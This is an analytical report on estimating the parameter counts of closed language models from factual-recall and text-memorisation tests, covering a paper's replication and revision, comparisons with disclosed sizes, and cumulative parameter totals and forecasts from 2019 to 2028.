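The first version of the paper gave a much higher estimate for GPT-5.5 of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. It used 89 open-weight models and a different scoring rule, which gave one point for a correct answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer.

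Two outside researchers re-ran Li's code and found that it did not match the paper. Under the original rule, a model that gets 10% of the answers in a tier right and 90% wrong scores −0.8 for that tier. The paper stated that negative tier scores counted in full, but the code set them to zero.

That mostly raised the scores of small models, which tend to guess when they don't know the answer. This made the line flatter, so the same difference in accuracy implied a larger difference in size. Under the original line, a model that scored ten points higher than another was estimated to have 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times in the replication.

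The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about computer scientists who share their name with another researcher. One was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer. Removing these questions and leaving negative scores in place lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size.

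Li agreed. He had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. His reply listed estimates for a dozen combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, all with the original questions. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the line explains:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Models used for the line | $R^2$ | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
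|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None occur | All 89 | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| 1 point | Raised to zero | All 89 | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| 1 point | Counted in full | All 89 | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |
| Nothing | None occur | 37 mixture-of-experts models | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion |
| 1 point | Counted in full | 37 mixture-of-experts models | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion |

(The published estimate of 9.7 trillion was for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, while the table shows the estimate for the model without it.) Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models and that he should have published a range.

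One reader objected to the replication's correction, arguing that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that raising negative scores to zero gives a better fit to the models whose sizes are known. Without that step, $R^2$ fell from 0.917 to 0.784 in Li's table. The objection is a good argument against treating 1.5 trillion as the corrected answer, because accuracy on known models is the only direct test of a scoring rule. It is weaker support for the higher figures, because rules in the revision with an $R^2$ between 0.90 and 0.94 gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion.

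The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* drops the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and no rule is needed for handling negative ones. The fit is slightly worse than that of the best alternative, with an $R^2$ of 0.910 instead of 0.936, but Li prefers a rule that leaves less room for tuning. He also filtered the questions again, which left 1,311. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters with the old questions and no penalty, so the fall to 4.7 trillion comes from the new set of questions and the four additional models, not from the scoring rule.

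The next table compares the three sets of estimates. All the models have extended reasoning on except DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have it. The revision's figures come from putting the published scores into the formula.

| Model | First version | Replication | Revision | 90% range in the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 0.6–6.2 trillion |
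| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.74 trillion | 0.23–2.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.66 trillion | 0.76 trillion | 0.24–2.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (true size 0.67 trillion) | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 0.64 trillion | 0.2–2.1 trillion |

All three come close to DeepSeek-V3's true size, which is within the range of sizes the line was fitted to. They differ most for the closed models at the top.

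### Refusals and lucky guesses

Without a penalty, a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer, so the method underestimates the size of models that often refuse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to 49 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk the model by a factor of more than 20. Li attributes most of the drop to refusals, which rose from 15% to 85% of tier 5 questions, so the newer model may hold as much knowledge as the older one.

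Penalizing wrong answers favors models that refuse more often. If each wrong answer loses a point and Li raises negative tier scores to zero, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning rises from 0.54 to 1.2 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion, eliminating the fourfold gap between the two estimates.

Guessing also seems to raise scores in the hardest tier. SmolLM2-360M, which has 0.36 billion parameters, got 18% of the tier 7 questions right, while GPT-5.5 got 20%. A model that small can't plausibly know that many obscure facts, so either some of the answers are easy to guess or the grading is too lenient.

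Li describes the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not strictly true, because the line can also overestimate. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion, more than five times the actual number.

### Comparison with other evidence

Musk's statements about Grok allow a rough test of the method on closed models. The revision's line gives about 2.0 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, while Musk put them at 3 trillion. The two models have almost identical scores, 76.8% and 76.6%, which fits xAI's account that they share a base model. The line gives 0.7 trillion for Grok 4.20, which is apparently the version Musk said had about 0.5 trillion. All three of his figures are well within the prediction intervals, and the estimates also show the drop in size from Grok 4 to the later model.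 This is some of the best evidence for the method, although it depends on Musk's figures being right.

The revision implies about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4, close to the first version's estimate, and the leaked size is still near the top of the range. The revision implies about 390 billion for GPT-4o, roughly double the 2024 estimate based on speed and price but just within that estimate's range.

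### Total parameters matter more than active ones

The replication supported two of Li's findings that bear on a cumulative total. The first is that a mixture-of-experts model's recall depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Among 41 such models in the revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain 41%. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, so that a question about a Maine town may need only a few of them and one about a Norwegian bridge may need others.

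Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Most of those in the first version had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow to explain much. The replication therefore also compared prediction errors and found a much smaller difference. Estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.49 when based on total parameters and 1.69 when based on active parameters.

Still, the finding gives knowledge tests an advantage over speed and training compute, especially for very sparse models.

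Li also considered fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models, because the leading closed models probably have that design. That would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters. But that line was no better at predicting the sizes of open-weight mixture-of-experts models, so he kept the line fitted to all models.

### Which versions share a base model

The same questions can help distinguish new base models from derivatives. Separately trained models rarely give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong, while the median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. Li treats a rate of 30% or more as a sign of shared parameters, 10 to 30% as a sign of further training on a common base, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training.

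By this standard, GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 each had their own training run, since consecutive versions in the series all have less than 10% agreement. A count of base models would then include all four, at roughly half a trillion to a trillion parameters each. The test gives higher agreement for the DeepSeek-V3 series, as expected for models built on one base, with 23% between V3 and V3.1 and 33% between V3.1 and V3.2.

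The evidence for any one pair is thin, because it comes from only 7 to 71 shared mistakes. There are also false positives. GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from competing companies, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 38% of 21 questions. Both may have learned the same error from the web, or one may have learned from text that the other generated. Low agreement doesn't prove that a model is new either, since heavy retraining of an old base could also reduce agreement.

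### Recall and the densing law

The other finding to survive is that recall at a given size has barely improved over time. Li tested it against the densing law, the claim that developers keep packing more ability into each parameter. The 2024 paper that proposed the law defines a model's capability density as

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{effective size}}{\text{actual size}}$$

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 7 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. Across 29 open-weight base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

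If that applied to obscure facts, new models would score higher than old ones of the same size. To check, Li added the release date to the regression:

$$A=\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}N+\beta_2\,t$$

Here $t$ is the release date in months. A density that doubles every 3.5 months, the rate that Li used, has the same effect on the score as doubling $N$ every 3.5 months. With $\beta_1$ at about 0.15, this means

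$$\beta_2=\frac{\beta_1\log_{10}2}{3.5}\approx0.0129$$

or about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over a year, the law would have added 15 points and the models gained between one and two.

To test this result, the replication allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the versions with extended reasoning, left out the open-weight reference models, and tried both treatments of negative scores. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, far below the predicted rate.

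Li called this a falsification of the densing law, which goes too far. The law describes general test performance, much of which depends on skills. One method of long division works for every pair of numbers, so better training can teach a small model to do what once took a large one. A founding year takes 9 bits however well the developer trains the model. Li's own comparison with other tests shows the difference:

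| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions, with more reasoning | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge in many subjects | 0.58 points |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.03 points |

The figure for Li's own test is slightly lower than in the main regression because it comes from the 93 calibration models. The results support the densing law for reasoning and contradict it only for recall.

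Recall is useful for estimating a model's size because the relationship between the two has so far been stable. Better training can raise reasoning scores without adding parameters, so a line fitted to the reasoning scores of 2024 models would overestimate the size of models trained two years later. The relationship between recall and size could still change. If developers train less on the obscure web and more on text generated by other models, future models may know fewer facts per parameter, and a line fitted to earlier models' recall would underestimate their size.

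### Other knowledge tests

Scores on existing tests could also be used to estimate size, but some track it much more closely than others. Li fitted a line to published scores on each of the four other tests in the table and compared it with a line for his own test on the same models. Size explained 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores, compared with 99% for his own test. For GPQA Diamond, the figures were 52% and 90%. The SimpleQA result is based on only ten models, and developers rarely publish SimpleQA scores for small models.

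*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger factual test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing firm where they work, published a chart of accuracy against total parameters alongside it. The test also scores how well models recognise gaps in their knowledge, but plain accuracy is better for estimating size because a score that rewards admitting ignorance depends partly on how the developer trained the model to respond.

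Adding questions would remove only a small part of the error. With Li's 1,311 questions, the random choice of questions shifts GPT-5.5's score by less than one percentage point, which changes its estimated size by less than 16%. Most of the threefold uncertainty comes from differences between models of the same size, such as their training text and how readily they guess, which would also affect a longer test.

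### Lower bounds from famous texts

Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore avoids factual questions altogether. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests how well models can continue well-known texts, such as *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Larger models memorise more of them. The method needs only the text that a model returns. (In 2024, researchers used output probabilities to recover a closed model's internal width, the length of the vectors it works with, but not its size.)

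The test uses 37 famous texts and, for comparison, 4 obscure ones. It takes 100 passages from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asks the model for the next word, phrasing the question five ways. This requires 123,000 prompts per model. A passage counts as correct if any of the five answers is right. The model's profile consists of 444 numbers, two for each famous text and length, which are its accuracy and how far that exceeds its accuracy on the obscure texts.

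A standard technique, principal component analysis, then reduces the profile to a single index $z$, the weighted combination of the 444 numbers on which the models differ most. Fitting the index to 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters gave

$$N\approx41\,e^{0.62z}$$

with $N$ in billions. An increase of 1 in the index nearly doubles the estimated size. The curve explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of 2, so half of the estimate serves as a lower bound.

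The method also compares models in pairs. For each text, it averages the difference in accuracy between two models over the six lengths. If neither model is better, the average is as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs of these averages in many ways and checks how often their sum is as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the model with the higher accuracy counts as the larger. Among the 19 dense models, this was right for about 90% of the pairs in which the test identified a larger model. The size of the largest dense model that a closed model beats is another lower bound, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two. Choosing the highest bound adds some risk, because one mistaken win over a large model is enough to make it wrong.

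Size estimates from memorised text seem to stay more accurate than those from factual questions when developers fine-tune a model. Li's test underestimates Hermes 3 405B by a factor of 18 and its successor, Hermes 4 405B, by a factor of 7, but the text method puts both within a factor of 2 of their true size. This evidence is slightly weaker than it appears, since both models build on Llama 3.1 405B and one was still in the calibration set when the other was left out.

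Nikolić reports that none of the lower bounds for 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models exceeded the model's true size, but one appears to. The paper lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion, and gives a lower bound of 151 billion. The model is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share some components, so the bound is about 7% too high.

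The other lower bounds are correct but often far below the true size. The median bound is about 31% of the true size, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters, gets a bound of only 111 billion. Multiplying every bound by three would be a poor fix, because the right multiplier ranges from about 1 to 9.

The next table sets some of the results for closed models beside estimates from Li's revised line, all without extended reasoning:

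| Model | Lower bound (Nikolić) | Estimate from Li's line | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.4–4.0 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion | 15–157 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion | 9–88 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion | 240 billion | 76–770 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
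| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion | 340 billion | 105 billion–1.1 trillion |

The two methods conflict only for Claude Sonnet 4, whose lower bound is well above the top of Li's range. Since the model refused most of the hard questions in Li's test, the lower bound is more credible. For most of the other models, the bound is far below Li's estimate, so it barely narrows the range.

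Many of the bounds are the same because they are the sizes of comparison models. The largest dense models in the set have 405 billion parameters, so no pairwise comparison can give a higher bound. Opus 4.6 has a bound of 433 billion only because half of its estimated size is slightly more than 405 billion. If it had several trillion parameters, that would be hard to show with this method.

Nikolić's bounds for OpenAI's main models stay near 110 billion parameters from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that the company may have stopped making its models larger and improved them in other ways, but the bounds are too loose to show that. MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, has the same bound as GPT-5.4.

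## How parameter totals have grown since 2019

There appears to be no published running total of AI model parameters. The closest is Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain since 2017* (2025), which counts each model once, whatever its parameter count. Our World in Data also charts the parameter counts of notable models but does not add them up. A running total therefore has to be calculated from individual releases.

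### A series of 20 large models

The series below covers 20 language models whose developers stated their sizes. Nearly all were among the largest disclosed models of their time. The series counts each base model once, using its total parameters. It excludes figures from leaks, outside estimates and executives' remarks, such as Musk's statement that Grok 3 has 3 trillion parameters.

| Year | Models (total parameters in billions) |
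|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5), NVIDIA's Megatron-LM (8.3), Google's T5 (11) |
| 2020 | Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17), OpenAI's GPT-3 (175) |
| 2021 | Google's Switch (1,600) and GLaM (1,200), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao 2.0 (1,750), Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing (530) |
| 2022 | Google's PaLM (540), the BigScience project's BLOOM (176) |
| 2023 | The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B (180) |
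| 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (405), DeepSeek-V3 (671) |
| 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (1,000), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1,000) |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1,600), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2,800), Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (2,400), Mistral Large 4 (1,000) |

The developer's figure is the only evidence of parameter count for GPT-3, GLaM, PaLM and a few other models without public weights, including Qwen3-Max. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* gives Qwen3-Max's size and reports that Alibaba kept the weights private. Alibaba released a preview in September 2025, according to Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026).

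Reports of Qwen3.8's size conflict. TMTPost gave 3.5 trillion parameters, but the model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, gives 2.4 trillion. The card also lists the model's dimensions, which support the lower figure. Each of the 92 layers has 512 experts to choose from and one that every token uses. If each expert consists of three grids of 8,192 by 2,048 weights, as is usual, the number of parameters in the experts is

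$$92\times513\times3\times8{,}192\times2{,}048\approx2.38\text{ trillion}$$

The same check works for Kimi K3. Its experts contain about 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, based on the dimensions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

Some famous releases add nothing to the series. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). DeepSeek built it on V3's base model, which is already in the 2024 total.

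### Yearly additions and growth

The next table shows the running total for the series, with and without the three mixture-of-experts models of 2021 (Switch, Wu Dao 2.0 and GLaM). Parameter counts are in billions, and growth is the running total divided by the previous year's.

| Year | Added | Running total | Growth | Added, without the three | Running total, without the three | Growth, without the three |
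|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | 21 | – | 21 | 21 | – |
| 2020 | 192 | 213 | 10.2× | 192 | 213 | 10.2× |
| 2021 | 5,080 | 5,293 | 24.9× | 530 | 743 | 3.5× |
| 2022 | 716 | 6,009 | 1.14× | 716 | 1,459 | 1.96× |
| 2023 | 180 | 6,189 | 1.03× | 180 | 1,639 | 1.12× |
| 2024 | 1,076 | 7,265 | 1.17× | 1,076 | 2,715 | 1.66× |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 9,265 | 1.28× | 2,000 | 4,715 | 1.74× |
| 2026 (to early December) | 7,800 | 17,065 | 1.84× | 7,800 | 12,515 | 2.65× |

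From the end of 2019 to late 2026, the total rose about 820-fold, doubling roughly every nine months. This doubling time mostly reflects how small the total was in 2019, and leaving out the three models barely changes it. Measured from the end of 2021, the doubling time is about three years with the three models and 15 months without them.

Adding even one model can change the estimated doubling time. In November 2021, Alibaba's research academy built a version of its M6 model with 10 trillion parameters, about twice as many as the four models listed for that year combined. According to TMTPost, training took 10 days on 512 chips, and the model was less capable than today's small open models. The series excludes it because it would dominate the totals. Including it would lengthen the doubling time since 2021 to about six years.

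Sparsity alone is a poor reason to exclude the models of 2021. GLaM used about 8% of its parameters for each token and Kimi K3 uses less than 4%, so a rule against sparse models would also remove every model from 2026. A better reason is that some of the early models, M6 in particular, were experiments in reaching a high parameter count with little training. But any cut-off for "too little training" would be arbitrary, so the table shows both versions.

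The low addition for 2023 owes much to secrecy. Including GPT-4 at its leaked size would make the year's addition 11 times as large.

The series is also a minimum, since it omits many models with known sizes. For 2024, it leaves out Grok-1 and Snowflake Arctic, which Longpre and colleagues list among the popular models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The omissions for 2026 are larger:

- LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Eastmoney's *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a column on an investor site.
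- Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion.
- The smaller V4 Flash has 284 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a model with 375 billion and compares it with four other open-weight models with 428 to 975 billion each.

If all of these have their own base models and came out in 2026, they would raise the number of parameters added that year by 6 trillion, from 7.8 to 13.8 trillion.

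### The parameter gap

The main study of model growth in the early part of this period is the 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues. It covers 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022, 80% of them from after 2010. The researchers chose models by criteria similar to Epoch AI's current ones, and kept only the largest when a paper described several sizes.

They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size over time:

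| Models | Number | Doubling time | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | No clear trend | 0.00 |

A blog version of the study by Villalobos and colleagues covers 237 models and gives a doubling time of 4.0 months instead of 4.2. An earlier Epoch AI dataset had suggested three to five months for language models, but that range was estimated by eye.

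The researchers split the recent models into two groups because so few had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, a range they called the parameter gap. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they assumed a single growth trend with random scatter and simulated 10,000 datasets of 238 models. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of about 1 in 100,000. That figure must be an extrapolation, since 10,000 simulations are too few to measure such a rare event. For language models alone, the probability was about 2%, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

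The researchers favoured two explanations. The first was that training a model above about 20 billion parameters meant splitting it across several machines, which took a lot of engineering work. Once a developer had done that work, a model of 60 billion parameters took little more effort than one of 40 billion. The second was that GPT-3 was ten times the size of earlier language models, so anyone trying to beat it had to build something of similar size. They correctly predicted that the gap would close within a few years. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, falls within it.

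Splitting the data also affects the trends. A group limited to models below 20 billion parameters excludes larger models, however late they appear, which flattens its trend line. Part of the difference between four and eight months would therefore arise even if all models followed one trend. The researchers warned that splitting such a small sample risked overfitting.

The 27 largest models contribute most to a cumulative total. Their sizes showed no growth, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a fall of about 60% a year to a rise of about 58%. A few early mixture-of-experts models, including Switch, made the language models above the gap appear to shrink, and the trend was flat without them. If the largest models stay the same size, each new one adds only a steady amount to the total, even while smaller models double in size every eight months.

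The four-month doubling time did not hold in later years. Four more years at that rate would have made models about 2,800 times larger. Kimi K3 is only about five times the size of PaLM, which came out four years earlier, so the largest disclosed model size doubled roughly every 21 months between the two releases.

### Why leading models got smaller

Leading models grew quickly until early 2023. According to Erdil, OpenAI's models went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. He estimates from speed and price that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a few hundred billion each. If growth had continued at the rate seen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

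Open-weight models provide firmer evidence. As of December 2024, the two best open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. Both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that developers began to train on more text per parameter. The best-known change was from about 1.7 tokens per parameter to the Chinchilla law's 20. For a fixed amount of training compute, model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter, so this change makes a model about 3.4 times smaller.

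Many developers then trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because ChatGPT's success had brought them far more users to serve and smaller models take less compute to run. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both have about 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text.

Erdil gives several other reasons:

- **Distillation.** Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, for instance on text that the larger one has written. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way.
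- **Reasoning.** A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to be fast, which favours a smaller model.
- **Synthetic data.** Developers can spend compute on generating better training text instead of on a larger model.

If he is right about distillation, companies released smaller models but did not necessarily build smaller ones. A total of published models excludes any large model that exists only to train smaller ones.

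### The return to trillions of parameters

Erdil expected the shrinkage to end because the change to the Chinchilla ratio could happen only once and better hardware was making larger models affordable. The models with disclosed sizes did grow again, but mostly by adding parameters that each token doesn't use:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
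| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion |

Kimi K3 has seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but only a quarter as many active ones. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. It was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot AI released its weights on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

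If only active parameters are counted, however, no year since 2022 has added as many as 2022 did, unless Qwen3-Max, whose active count Alibaba has not stated, is unusually dense. PaLM and BLOOM, the two dense models listed for 2022, have 716 billion active parameters between them, while the four models of 2026 have 297 billion.

Sparse designs also let smaller companies build trillion-parameter models. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used at least ten times as many chips, of an older type, for GPT-4.5. Chang cites a brokerage report that Chinese developers were rapidly moving from the billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024 to trillion-parameter ones. Alibaba, one of those developers, owns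 the newspaper that published Chang's article, but the open-weight releases support the claim.

### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecasts turned out

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% chance that the largest leading models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The first forecast was right about the direction, but open-weight models grew more slowly than it predicted. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max reached 1 trillion parameters in the second half of 2025. In April 2026, V4 Pro fell just short of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. Kimi K3 was the first model in the series to pass that figure, about a year later than Erdil expected.

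But he was mainly writing about closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, and nobody outside the companies can say whether *most* models of that generation were larger than GPT-4. Grok 3 supports the forecast if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is right. The estimate for GPT-5 from factual recall is 1.9 trillion, just above the threshold, but the range is 0.6 to 6.2 trillion.

The second forecast runs until about 2028. Tenfold growth in three years requires sizes to grow about 2.15-fold a year. The size of the largest open-weight model grew faster than that between July 2025 and July 2026, from 1 to 2.8 trillion parameters. At that pace, it would increase 22-fold in three years. But one year is little evidence, and the growth looks different if Grok 3 is included, since it already had 3 trillion parameters in February 2025, slightly more than Kimi K3 has.

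Erdil also guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be better for most customers than models with 100 trillion, because the smaller models could use more computation on each answer at the same price. All the models listed for 2025 and 2026 are in the lower part of that range.

### What people download

Large models have also changed the averages on the Hugging Face Hub, but not what most people download. The download data from Longpre and colleagues, which run from June 2020 to August 2025, also include a mean for 2024:

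| Year | Mean size of a downloaded model | Median size |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 827 million | 326 million |
| 2024 | 1.76 billion | – |
| 2025 | 20.8 billion | 406 million |

Most of the 25-fold rise in the mean came between 2024 and 2025. *Estimating the Cumulative Parameter Count of Published AI Models* attributes it to mixture-of-experts models and quantisation (storing parameters in fewer bits).

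A few very popular, very large models are enough to raise the mean this much, while the median rose by only a quarter. DeepSeek R1 accounted for 2.8% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, so that share alone would add about 19 billion to the mean, nearly the whole of the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough, because the 2.8% and the mean come from different samples and periods, but it shows that a rising mean is a poor guide to ordinary use.

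A cumulative total depends on the models that developers create, not on downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that newly created models are larger on average than downloaded ones, and that the gap is widening. They suggest that developers are building large models faster than most users can run them. According to Eastmoney, for example, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s.

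### Extrapolating the total

A forecaster could extend the running total in several reasonable ways, but they give very different results:

| Assumption | Running total at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Growth continues at the 2021–2026 rate | 27 trillion |
| Every year adds as much as 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Growth continues at the 2021–2026 rate, without the three sparse models of 2021 | 39 trillion |
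| Growth continues at the 2026 rate | 58 trillion |
| Growth continues at the 2019–2026 rate | 116 trillion |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, although all five are based on the same releases and extend only two years ahead. A single model could exceed any of them, since Nesov projects that the largest model of 2028 will have 240 trillion parameters, twice the highest total in the table.

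Forecasting the number of large models and their mean size separately is more useful than forecasting their total parameter count. The series has two models averaging 1 trillion parameters for 2025 and four averaging 1.95 trillion for 2026. The yearly addition therefore rose 3.9-fold, because the number of models and their mean size each roughly doubled. The growth in size is more reliable, since the number of models partly depends on which ones the series includes. A forecaster can also compare a projected size with the memory of upcoming chips, which is impossible with a total over many models.

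Even an accurate forecast of the total would be of little use for estimating training compute. V4 Pro adds four times as many parameters to the total as Llama 3.1 405B. But with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, it took about $9.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Llama.

The total also wouldn't show when AI will match the human brain. TMTPost compares parameters to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and says the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion of them. Most of the extrapolations above would reach the lower number within a few years of 2028, but that would have no special meaning, since the parameters belong to separate models that don't work together. The comparison is doubtful even for a single model because, as TMTPost also notes, a large capacity does not guarantee intelligence.

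The link between size and capability is stronger for individual models. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, compared the scores of nine open-weight models with their total parameter counts and found a correlation of 0.82. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.96. The test also depends heavily on knowledge, which favours large models.

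Larger models did not always score higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored three models with about 1 trillion parameters, including Mistral Large 4, despite being roughly half their size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than the original with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Because the two share a base model, Kimi K3.1 Pro adds no parameters to a total that counts each base model once.

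## How filling in missing sizes changes the total

The series of 20 large models leaves out every model whose developer has not stated its size. An omitted model adds nothing to the sum, so the series' total of 17 trillion parameters is certainly too low. How far it falls short depends on how one estimates the missing sizes. For seven well-known closed models, different versions of a single test of factual recall give estimates of their combined size that range from 8 to 24 trillion parameters.

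### Missing not at random

Missing sizes cause little error in the estimated total if large and small models are equally likely to lack them. If a random third of the sizes for 3,000 models were missing, the other 2,000 models would have roughly the same mean size as the full set, so multiplying their sum by 1.5 would give a fair estimate of the total. If the chance of a size being missing depended only on the year of release, the same method would work for each year separately, with a different multiplier for each.

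Model sizes are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Wan and colleagues noted that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models that used the most, and sizes seem to follow the same pattern. The disclosed models are therefore a biased sample, and the sample alone can't be used to measure the bias. For example, nine models might have disclosed sizes of 100 billion parameters each, while a tenth has an undisclosed size of 5 trillion. The known sizes add up to 0.9 trillion, and scaling up for the missing model gives 1 trillion, but the true total is 5.9 trillion.

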